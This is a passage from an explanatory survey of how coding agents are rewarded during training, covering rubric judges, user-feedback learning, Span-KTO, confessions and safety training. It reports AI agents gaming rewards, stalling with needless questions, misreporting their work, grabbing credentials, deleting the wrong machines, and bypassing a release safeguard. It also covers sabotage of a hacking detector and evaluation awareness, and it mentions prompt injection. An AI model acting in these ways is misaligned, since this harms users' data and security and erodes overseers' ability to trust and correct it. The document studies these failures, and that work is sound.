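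Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics list. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for things it should avoid or get right. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for what to avoid. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with different weights. The judges without the rubric were models, not patients or doctors, and they were instructed to rate conciseness and count false claims, so they may have been particularly hard on long answers.

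The study did not include code, but the growth of CSS and JavaScript under Qwen's static judges looks much the same. A coding rubric can easily list additions, such as a new test, a comment or an error message, but listing every unnecessary thing an agent might do is harder. A policy could satisfy such a rubric by adding unneeded tests, comments and error handlers to the two-line calendar fix.

Developers can't always afford a panel of strong models to detect such problems, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper warning sign. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to do what the rubric describes without being shown it. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost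 to the end of training, so they didn't indicate when to stop.

### Penalties for habits that appear during training

Cursor addresses gaps in its reward by monitoring the policy and adding rewards when unwanted behavior appears. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. During training, Cursor also noticed that the policy had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used only the terminal instead of its other tools. Neither behavior would make a test fail, but a user would have to delete the comments.

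Composer 2 also has a penalty for length, which addresses the growth that rubrics tend to encourage:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted sum of the rollout's tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q control the shape of the curve. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 when x is 3, 4 when x is 8, and 6 when x is 15, so the first 3 units of effort add as much penalty as the next 5 or the 7 after that. Extra work is penalized more heavily on an easy request, where the user would notice the delay, than on a long one. According to Cursor, the policy learned to make several tool calls at once as a result.

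A length penalty may also teach the policy new habits. The sum x counts reasoning, tool calls and the final message separately, so if reasoning is penalized more than text inside a tool call, the policy can reduce its penalty by moving its reasoning into comments. This might explain the comments that Cursor saw, but Cursor has not published the weights used in the sum or said what caused the comments.

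Cursor also does not explain how it computes the style and communication rewards, or report a training run without them, so their contribution is unknown. It does use written rubrics to evaluate the trained model. These cover the quality of code and comments, how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, and whether it leaves the code unchanged when the user only asked a question.

OpenAI stated a similar aim in May 2025 for codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent. It said it had used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to produce code close to human style and to what people prefer in pull requests. The statement describes the goal but not the reward, which could involve a reward model, a rubric judge or both.

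### Which scores are reliable enough to optimise

The safest scores to optimise are those for behaviour that leaves a record, because a developer can check a suspicious score against it. A browser recording shows whether a button works, and a log of tool calls shows whether the agent finished its to-do list or used only the terminal. The interactive web-page judge is also the only scorer here that has both some support from people's ratings and a training run in which the code did not grow longer. It is less suitable for judging taste. The Qwen team lists natural animation, a comfortable visual hierarchy and overall polish among the qualities that current evaluators struggle to assess.

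Themis is accurate enough on security and memory use to help choose between finished solutions. Using it as the main reward is less well supported, because nobody has yet shown how a policy behaves after thousands of updates against those scores. Themis is weakest on running time, which developers can usually judge better by running the code under controlled conditions.

Readability scores are less certain. Themis is wrong on about one pair in eight even when the pairs resemble its training data, and METR's study showed how often maintainers disagree as well. It is reasonable to use a readability score to separate a tidy solution from a messy one when both pass the tests, but small differences in the score are weak grounds for updating the model. A long training run also needs people to read the code regularly.

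Rewards for communication have the least supporting evidence. Themis has no criterion for an agent's messages, the Qwen judges score pages and repositories rather than messages, and Cursor gives no accuracy figures for its communication reward. The closest experiment used medical answers, and training on rubrics made them almost three times as long and, in the panel's view, less accurate. A developer who rewards good messages should at least track their length and have people compare samples from before and during training.

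## Learning from developers' reactions

Paid comparisons and written rubrics take people time to produce, whereas users of a coding assistant react to its work as they use it. They keep or undo an edit, paste in an error message, rephrase a request, or go on to the next task. Each reaction is some evidence about the preceding work, from the person who knows what the request meant. Companies that run coding assistants can collect huge numbers of these reactions, but turning them into a reward is difficult.

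### Accepted suggestions and corrected code

Code completion is the simplest case, because the user accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds. Cursor's Tab model predicts the user's next edit and can also show nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the user accepts with probability p, then

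expected reward for showing = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on what the model could show next. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the gain came from leaving out unwanted ones.

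After a user rejects a suggestion, their own code may show what the right suggestion would have been, which the rejection alone doesn't. In *Echo*, a project at Tencent Cloud, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded the code before and after the cursor at each request and waited until the user had finished working in that spot. They treated the code that was then between those two parts as the correct answer, and had a language model shorten it to the length of a useful suggestion. Training on these answers raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method assumes that code is right if the user leaves it in place.

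### How Qwen labels a reply

Much of a user's reaction to a coding agent appears in their next message. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations in which senior engineers at its own company used a coding assistant for their daily work. These contain 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user message and the assistant's full response. The team removed the reasoning and long tool outputs, then used a judge model to label each user message as positive, negative or neutral towards the previous response. The judge had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt.

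After the calendar fix, for example, "Good, now do the same for the import" would be positive. "Add an import command" would be neutral, because a new request doesn't show that the user looked at the fix. "Revert it, real errors no longer show up" would be negative.

The judge also decides whether each reaction was fair. In one example in its instructions, a user complains that the assistant can't read a file. That reaction is negative but unfair, because another program has locked the file. In another example, a user reads only the first line of a recursive function and approves it, although the function has no stopping condition. The instructions call such undeserved approval dangerous and say not to use it as a positive example.

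The judge rated 98.9% of users' evaluations as reasonable and about 0.8% of the complaints as unfair. These figures depend on the judge's accuracy, since it can identify undeserved approval only if it detects the bug that the user missed. The team also reports that users complained in 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations and 7.6% in successful ones, but the same judge had determined which conversations failed.

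Excluding the opening messages, which only set the task, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers tended to object when something went wrong and to carry on when the work went well. The judge was highly confident about 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones.

| Reason for the complaint | Share of negative messages (%) |
|---|---|
| Right idea, faulty execution | 56.6 |
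| Misunderstood request | 21.1 |
| Something left out | 8.9 |
| Action beyond the request | 6.3 |
| Slow or roundabout work | 4.9 |
| Poor communication | 2.1 |

Good tests could have caught many of the faults in the first row. Misunderstandings are harder to test for, because a training task has a fixed description and no user to object that the agent changed the wrong button.

Reactions in general chat logs have been less useful for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Engineers' complaints may be easier to learn from because they often name a specific fault, such as a missing delete button.

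### Raising and lowering whole stretches of behaviour

Plain fine-tuning on these conversations would teach the policy to imitate even the responses that users rejected. One remedy is to give rejected responses less weight in the loss. At a weight of 0.8, the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks rose from 41.8% to 44.4%. At 0.5 it fell to 35.1%, and at 0, which removes the rejected responses entirely, it was 37.2%. A response that ends in a bug may still contain many sound steps, such as finding the right file, and the policy learns less from those steps when the response has less weight. Reweighting also only makes the policy imitate a mistake less, without training it to avoid the mistake.

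The Qwen team therefore developed Span-KTO. It adapts KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from single examples marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. A span is everything the assistant did in response to one request. For each span, the method measures how much more likely the policy is than the frozen reference model to produce it:

r = sum over the span's tokens of log(policy probability / reference probability)

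From r, the method subtracts z, a running average of r across spans, and computes a loss:

- loss for an approved span = −sigmoid(β × (r − z))
- loss for a rejected span = −sigmoid(−β × (r − z))

The full formula has a separate weight for each kind of span. The version above sets both to 1, which was the best of the three values the team tried for rejected spans. Spans with neutral reactions get ordinary next-token training.

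Suppose the user rejects change B, the assistant's response was 1,000 tokens long, β is 0.01 (the team's best value), and z is 0 for simplicity. At the start r is 0, and the loss is −sigmoid(0) = −0.5. If training makes every token 10% less likely, r = 1,000 × log(0.9) = −105, and the loss falls to −sigmoid(1.05) = −0.74. If every token became 10% more likely, the loss would rise to −0.28. Training therefore pushes the policy away from the whole response. This push weakens as the response becomes less likely, because the sigmoid flattens, which should protect some of the sound steps in the response.

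Span-KTO learns from recorded conversations and generates no new rollouts. It needs neither a test suite nor a separate reward model. The Qwen team chose not to train a reward model on developers' reactions because it expected a stronger policy to exploit one.

### What Span-KTO changed

On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 54.2% of tasks after plain fine-tuning and 59.8% after Span-KTO. On Aone-bench, an internal company benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Reweighting gained only 1 point on SWE-bench Verified. But on OctoBench, which measures how well an agent follows instructions, it scored 67.0%, close to Span-KTO's 67.4% and above the 62.3% for plain fine-tuning.

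The plain model learned from the same conversations, so familiarity with the company's code can't by itself explain the large gain on Aone-bench. The results depend heavily on the settings. Doubling β to 0.02 lowered the average on the three SWE-bench benchmarks from 47.8% to 43.8%, slightly below the best result from reweighting. The team compared values of β on those same benchmarks, so the final scores there are probably too high.

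The Qwen team also had a judge agent score the models' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in six categories that match the reasons for complaints. Span-KTO improved the scores by 0.5% to 6.8% on solved tasks. On tasks the models failed, it improved efficiency scores by 34.5%, communication by 26.5% and execution by 13.9%. According to the team, the model made fewer pointless retries and explained problems more clearly when it got stuck.

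A test reward gives 0 to every failed attempt, whether the agent reports the obstacle or wastes an hour, so users' reactions can add information about how well the agent behaves when it fails. Efficiency and communication improved most, which is surprising because they account for only 7% of complaints. One explanation is that a complaint about a bug lowers the probability of the whole response, including any repeated attempts and muddled explanations. However, the scores come from a model, and the two sets of failed tasks differ because Span-KTO solved more tasks.

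### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Qwen's conversations are a fixed collection. Cursor instead trains Composer on reactions to the version that is currently in use. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
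2. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of benchmarks, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become worse at something else.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and the cycle starts again.

The main argument for learning from real developers' reactions is that a training environment can reproduce a computer much more easily than the person using it, and real users don't have to be simulated. New versions need to be released quickly because the usual formula for updating a policy assumes that the attempts came from that same policy. Jain says this is why new Tab models were released so often, every 1.5 to 2 hours at the time. Composer's rewards are also noisy enough to require large batches, and training on an older version's attempts would make learning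 even harder.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With real-time training, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These improvements are small, and Cursor doesn't report starting rates or margins of error. If the reward used the same signs of approval, as seems likely, the results mainly confirm that training improved the measures it targeted, and are weaker evidence that the code became better.

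### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer exploited flaws in how it was rewarded. In one, Cursor initially discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then never received a negative reward.

Training didn't reinforce the discarded examples either. The habit probably grew because negative rewards lowered the probability of valid calls on hard tasks. Since probabilities add up to 1, everything else became more likely, including broken calls, which training didn't penalize. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

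In the other case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is sometimes right, as it would be for the vague calendar report. But the incentive to put off edits never reversed, and Cursor says the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if it hadn't changed the reward.

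Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function but don't give the reward values. The table below uses invented values to show how such a quirk could work. Under scheme 1, a rejected edit gets a reward of −1 and a kept edit gets 0. Scheme 2 uses the values from the Tab example. A question gets 0 under both schemes.

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Edit, scheme 1 | Edit, scheme 2 | Question |
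|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.10 | +0.65 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.80 | −0.05 | 0 |

Under scheme 2, asking a question is the better choice only when the chance of success is below 25%, so editing has the higher expected reward on most requests. Under scheme 1, asking is better unless success is certain. Training under scheme 1 continues to discourage edits even when they make up only one attempt in a hundred, because an edit still has a lower expected reward than a question.

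Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer edited code. It modified the reward function to stabilise that rate, but hasn't described the modification. In scheme 1, a reward for kept edits would be enough. A penalty for every question would also work, but it could teach the agent to guess when it should ask. Agents may already guess too much. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts.

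Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because people trying to finish a job will notice it, and each hack then serves as a bug report. That is plausible for broken tool calls and endless questions, which users see immediately, but it doesn't hold for faults they overlook.

### Silence and unexamined code

Most reactions express neither approval nor disapproval. Span-KTO trains on neutral spans by ordinary imitation, which makes them more likely, so it in effect treats silence as mild approval. That may be reasonable when the users are senior engineers who object readily, but it is riskier when users don't read the code.

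Users' decisions to keep code are ambiguous in the same way. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits. This rose to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and fell to 55.9% where people and agents both contributed. A reward for kept edits would therefore favour sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. But those sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.15 in sessions where both contributed and 0.12 where people wrote all the code.

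Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The projects may also be of different kinds, and an automatic scanner counted the vulnerabilities. Still, the figures don't support the idea that users keeping more of the code means it is safer.

### Pleasing a user and serving one

Even an explicit and sincere reaction measures how satisfied developers are, which can differ from how much the tool helps them. Among 2,898 engineers surveyed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although it saved them only 30 minutes a week. These engineers may value other things, such as less tedious work, but a reward based on their satisfaction would not show whether the tool made them faster.

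A reward model can predict approval accurately and still be a poor training signal on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when chatbot users would give a response a "Love" reaction. Across ten past versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. The researchers nevertheless recommend using it only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because by itself it would mostly reward a positive tone.

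OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. A small user trial did not reveal the fault because the users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

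The product was a chatbot, but a coding agent's reward could fail in the same way. If the reward depends on whether the user complains, a confident summary can score as well as a correct fix, at least until the code breaks. A trial that counts complaints would miss the same problem. The benchmarks in Cursor's cycle are a useful safeguard because they don't depend on the user's reaction, but standard evaluations may not be enough. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulations that models trained on user feedback could learn manipulative strategies that such evaluations might miss.

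### Late verdicts on long tasks

Most exchanges with coding agents are still short. The median Claude Code turn in *SWE-chat* lasted about 20 seconds, and users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. But Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. With a five-hour update cycle, Cursor might already have replaced the version of Composer that did the work by the time the user responds, so the reaction would no longer be to the current policy.

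Developers would also react less often, and each reaction would cover far more steps. Jackson and colleagues expect these reactions to be clearer, because developers would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But a complaint about a three-hour job doesn't show which of several hundred actions caused the problem. Written feedback on individual steps can partly supply that information.

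Slow feedback can still help developers decide what to train for. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training, Robinson (2026) describes how the company sorts users' ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, then uses such feedback to build evaluations and harder training tasks. Some of these evaluations test whether an agent asks for clarification or pushes back when it should, and whether it trusts a user who has already confirmed a decision.

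## Safe actions and honest reports

Users can only react to what they notice, so they may complain late or not at all if an agent overwrites an unsaved draft or describes a check it never ran. Tests don't catch these problems either, because they only run the final code. A program written to steal passwords can pass every test of whether it works, and a correct calendar fix earns a reward of 1 even if the agent erased an hour of the user's work while making it. Developers therefore train agents separately to refuse harmful requests, leave the user's files alone and report truthfully. Most of what is public about this training comes from system cards, the safety reports that laboratories publish with new models.

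### Refusing to write malicious code

OpenAI's current approach began with codex-1 in 2025. OpenAI already had data for training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, and it added a more detailed policy on malware and a pipeline to generate artificial requests, code snippets and environments involving malware. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the model was meant to learn from this data to refuse some high-risk requests, give only background or defensive help with others, and still assist with legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as programming an operating system's kernel. OpenAI does not disclose how it scored the responses, whereas DeepSeek described a separate safety reward model for R1.

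OpenAI measured the result with a "golden set" of test cases written by its policy experts. Codex-1 refused 98% of them, and both GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused all of them. A perfect score on this set is weak evidence, because an agent that refused every request would get one too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra both handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones, but that comparison covers general requests rather than malware.

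Malicious instructions can also come from a file or web page that the agent reads while it works, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI trained its Codex models to ignore such instructions, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did so in every case in an internal evaluation. Some of those attacks were simple, such as an instruction to output "HACKED!" as the final answer. The security company Gray Swan later used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer-use and other tool-use tasks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

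### Protecting the user's files

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the rollout. When training GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with reinforcement learning, it therefore added a second model that simulates a user and makes conflicting edits in the workspace while the policy is working. The policy receives a positive reward if it doesn't revert those edits.

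Suppose the simulated user renames a column in the calendar's export file while the agent is fixing the crash. The agent sees a change it didn't make, assumes something went wrong and restores the old file. The hidden tests were written before the user's edit, so they pass, and the test reward is 1. Only the additional reward distinguishes this rollout from one that kept the new column name.

The score for avoiding destructive actions was 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last gain is barely larger than the previous one, and the models also differ in other ways, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the simulated user contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training together with new prompts that have the agent ask the user about conflicting edits, so some of the later progress may come from the prompts.

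An agent can earn the reward for not reverting the user's work by never reverting anything, which doesn't help a user who asks it to undo its own changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports separate scores for the harder task of undoing the agent's own work after a long rollout while leaving the user's edits in place.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
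|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions but worse on the other two measures. Its perfect-reversion score was almost zero. OpenAI then trained its agents to revert their own changes while protecting a simulated user's work, and GPT-5.5 scored much higher. It still failed to preserve the user's work in more than 40% of these deliberately difficult cases.

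OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a measure that combines safety with task success. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting protected data in 88% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family, did so in 83%. Each model completed the task without overwriting anything in only 44% of attempts. If the two measures cover the same attempts, GPT-5.5 avoided damage but failed the task 44% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 39% of the time. A developer who looked only at avoidance would prefer GPT-5.5, but the combined score is the same for both. OpenAI had also used cautious prompts to support earlier models' scores, and it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them.

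Users soon encountered a related failure. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the model erased users' files in a handful of cases when it ran without a sandbox, which normally limits the files an agent can change. The model tried to point the home directory variable to a temporary folder and accidentally deleted the real home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. Training with a simulated user might not have prevented it, because there was no conflicting edit to respect. The failure is also a reason to keep the sandbox no matter how well a model scores.

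### Going beyond the request

An agent can also do harm by trying too hard. To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI takes past coding conversations among its own staff, cuts each one off at some point, and has a new model write the next turn. Another model simulates the tools' responses. A monitor then rates the turn's severity from 0 to 4, where level 3 is an action a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to.

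GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although both did so rarely. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it cleaned up three others without asking, which may have destroyed uncommitted work. In another, when a job couldn't read its files in cloud storage, the model searched hidden caches for login credentials and copied them to another machine.

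OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating everything as allowed unless the user clearly forbids it. It suspects that greater persistence at high reasoning effort contributed, and found the effect stronger with prompts that emphasise persistence. Test rewards could encourage the same habit, but this is a hypothesis, as OpenAI does not trace the problem to them. If an agent stops at an access restriction and asks for permission, its rollout fails the tests and earns 0, while a rollout that gets around the restriction may earn 1.

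While training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they arose across tasks. Several evaluations tested whether the model also avoided such behaviour in new situations. One, written after training had ended, placed models in a simulated workplace where they received a warning, such as a denied access request. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to reach the forbidden result in 64% of rollouts, and Astra did so in 19%. For another evaluation, OpenAI selected extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the real exercise in 1.3% of cases.

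Astra also did better in the simulated staff conversations, where 34 of 54,218 tasks received a flag at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A split this uneven would be very unusual if the two models were equally likely to cause such flags. However, flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. In one level 3 case, a user asked for an emergency release from a branch other than main. A safeguard allowed production releases only from the main branch, and Astra changed the release script to permit an exception.

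Three things make the overall improvement harder to interpret:

- Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated conversations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded all cases where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but a model need not write down its suspicions.
- The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be a drop in detection.
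- The UK AI Security Institute found cases in which Astra attacked outside targets during simulated hacking exercises. It did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The last result suggests that clear instructions still matter a great deal. OpenAI found the same with a written policy on when an agent must ask for confirmation. In difficult office tasks, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was already low and fell from 3.4% to 3.0%.

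### Reporting what was done and what failed

A user who trusts the final message may never look at the code, so a false message can undo the benefit of everything else. To make messages easy to check, OpenAI trained the first Codex agent to cite terminal logs and files as evidence for its account of its work. If the agent reports that the calendar fix passed all the tests, the user can open the log to check.

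Citations help less when the agent leaves something out or fabricates evidence. In one case at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. The script just assigned the expected answer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes training GPT-5-Codex to run tests repeatedly until they pass. A target like that does not reward the agent for admitting that the tests never passed.

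OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's honesty in two ways. First, it chose coding tasks likely to elicit false claims about completed actions, checks or work continuing in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. Second, it gave the models a question that called for a web search, but no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products normally use to discourage deception, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

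The improvement did not fully last. OpenAI reported that its November 2026 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

### Rewarding a confession separately

If a single score covers both the work and the report, an agent that admits to having special-cased a test can lower its own score. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a way around this problem in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues). After the model answers, they ask it for a confession, a report on how well it followed its instructions. The confession lists what the instructions required, in letter and in spirit, and states whether the answer met each requirement. A judge rewards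 the confession only for its honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the answer.

An example with invented numbers shows why the separation matters. Suppose an agent has cheated on a test, a pass is worth 1, and a report that the judge considers honest is worth 0.5. If the agent hides the cheat, the judge has a 20% chance of detecting it.

| What the agent reports | One combined reward | Reward for the confession alone |
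|---|---|---|
| Admits the cheat | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hides the cheat | 0.8 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

With a combined reward, the agent scores more than twice as much by hiding the cheat as by admitting it. With a separate reward, the agent has already received its 1 for the pass and cannot lose it by confessing, so honesty scores slightly higher, but only because the judge sometimes catches a lie. If the judge never did, honest and false confessions would both score 0.5. Joglekar and colleagues therefore assume that admitting misbehaviour is easier for the model than inventing a consistent cover story, and they found the most support for this where the misbehaviour was blatant.

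The team trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, including reward hacking. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so it depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. The model often confessed honestly even before much of this training, and the training improved its confessions only modestly. Confessions also can't reveal mistakes that the model hasn't detected.

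Confessions don't improve the work, since cheating still earns the full test reward, but they help developers detect cheating. A developer can discard rollouts with serious confessions or send them for review. However, if the developer then lowers the reward for the confessed cheat, this restores the combined reward and gives the model a reason to hide what it did.

### What else a model learns by cheating on tests

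Anthropic has tracked test cheating since at least the Claude 4 models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers reward hacking alongside the safety of agents that write code or operate a computer. Such cheating obviously produces bad code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues), which Anthropic published in November 2025, gives evidence that it can also lead to broader misalignment, a less obvious harm.

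The researchers gave a pretrained model information about some ways to cheat, either by training it further on artificial documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they were vulnerable to these tricks. One trick ends the test program early with a signal that means success. Another returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

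The model learned to cheat, as expected. When cheating rose sharply during training, the model's scores also worsened on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked simple questions about its goals, it often reasoned about how to hide them and appear well behaved. In one evaluation, it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking and tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

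Anthropic then applied the usual preference-based safety training, RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well again in conversations that resembled those prompts, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. This may be the study's most worrying result for a developer who trains mainly on tests and adds a preference stage at the end, because the problem would have seemed to be gone in chat evaluations.

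Three remedies worked. The first was to try to stop the model from learning to cheat, for instance by using a classifier or a preference model to penalise cheating during training. This helped only when it prevented the cheating. The second was to make the safety training more varied by including agentic tasks as well as chat. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

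The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the effect of cheating on a model depends partly on whether its instructions allowed it. Cheating against instructions may teach a model to be the kind that breaks rules, whereas a model with permission to cheat is only following instructions. The technique still leaves a coding agent that games its tests, so a developer would also need better tests or a monitor.

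The study shows that broad misbehaviour can follow from test cheating, but not how often it does. The researchers taught the model the tricks and chose environments vulnerable to them. In an ordinary training run, a model would have to discover the tricks itself, and developers would probably fix an environment once they saw the model cheating almost every time.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Comparing finished models avoids that artificial set-up, but makes it harder to identify the cause. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic data-processing, log-analysis, file-recovery and optimisation tasks. Each task had an honest solution and some natural opportunities to cheat, and the instructions did not mention monitoring. In one task, the agent had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, noticed it never loaded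 the prediction model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures.

DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, so the difference must come from later training. Thaman reads this as strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more reward hacking.

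The comparison is weaker evidence about test rewards in particular because, as Thaman acknowledges, the models differ in their entire post-training. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning or preference training, so its higher rate could come from their absence as much as from test rewards. The final R1, which combined test rewards with both kinds of training, would have been a useful third case, but it was not among the 13 models.

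The reported exploit rates also seem inconsistent with the sample size. Thaman describes ten instances per task family and six steps per instance, which makes 60 scored steps. A single exploit would then be 1.7% of a family's total, yet the rates for DeepSeek-V3 range from 0.4% to 0.8%. Including the longer chains of tasks that Thaman also ran does not resolve the discrepancy. Steps within one instance are also unlikely to be independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest. These problems could not easily explain a difference of more than 13 points, but they make the exact rates less reliable.

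The other models partly fit the same pattern. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, exploited 11.8% of cases, while GPT-4o exploited 0.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks, which shows that capable coding agents needn't have a high rate. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Either increase alone could be due to chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

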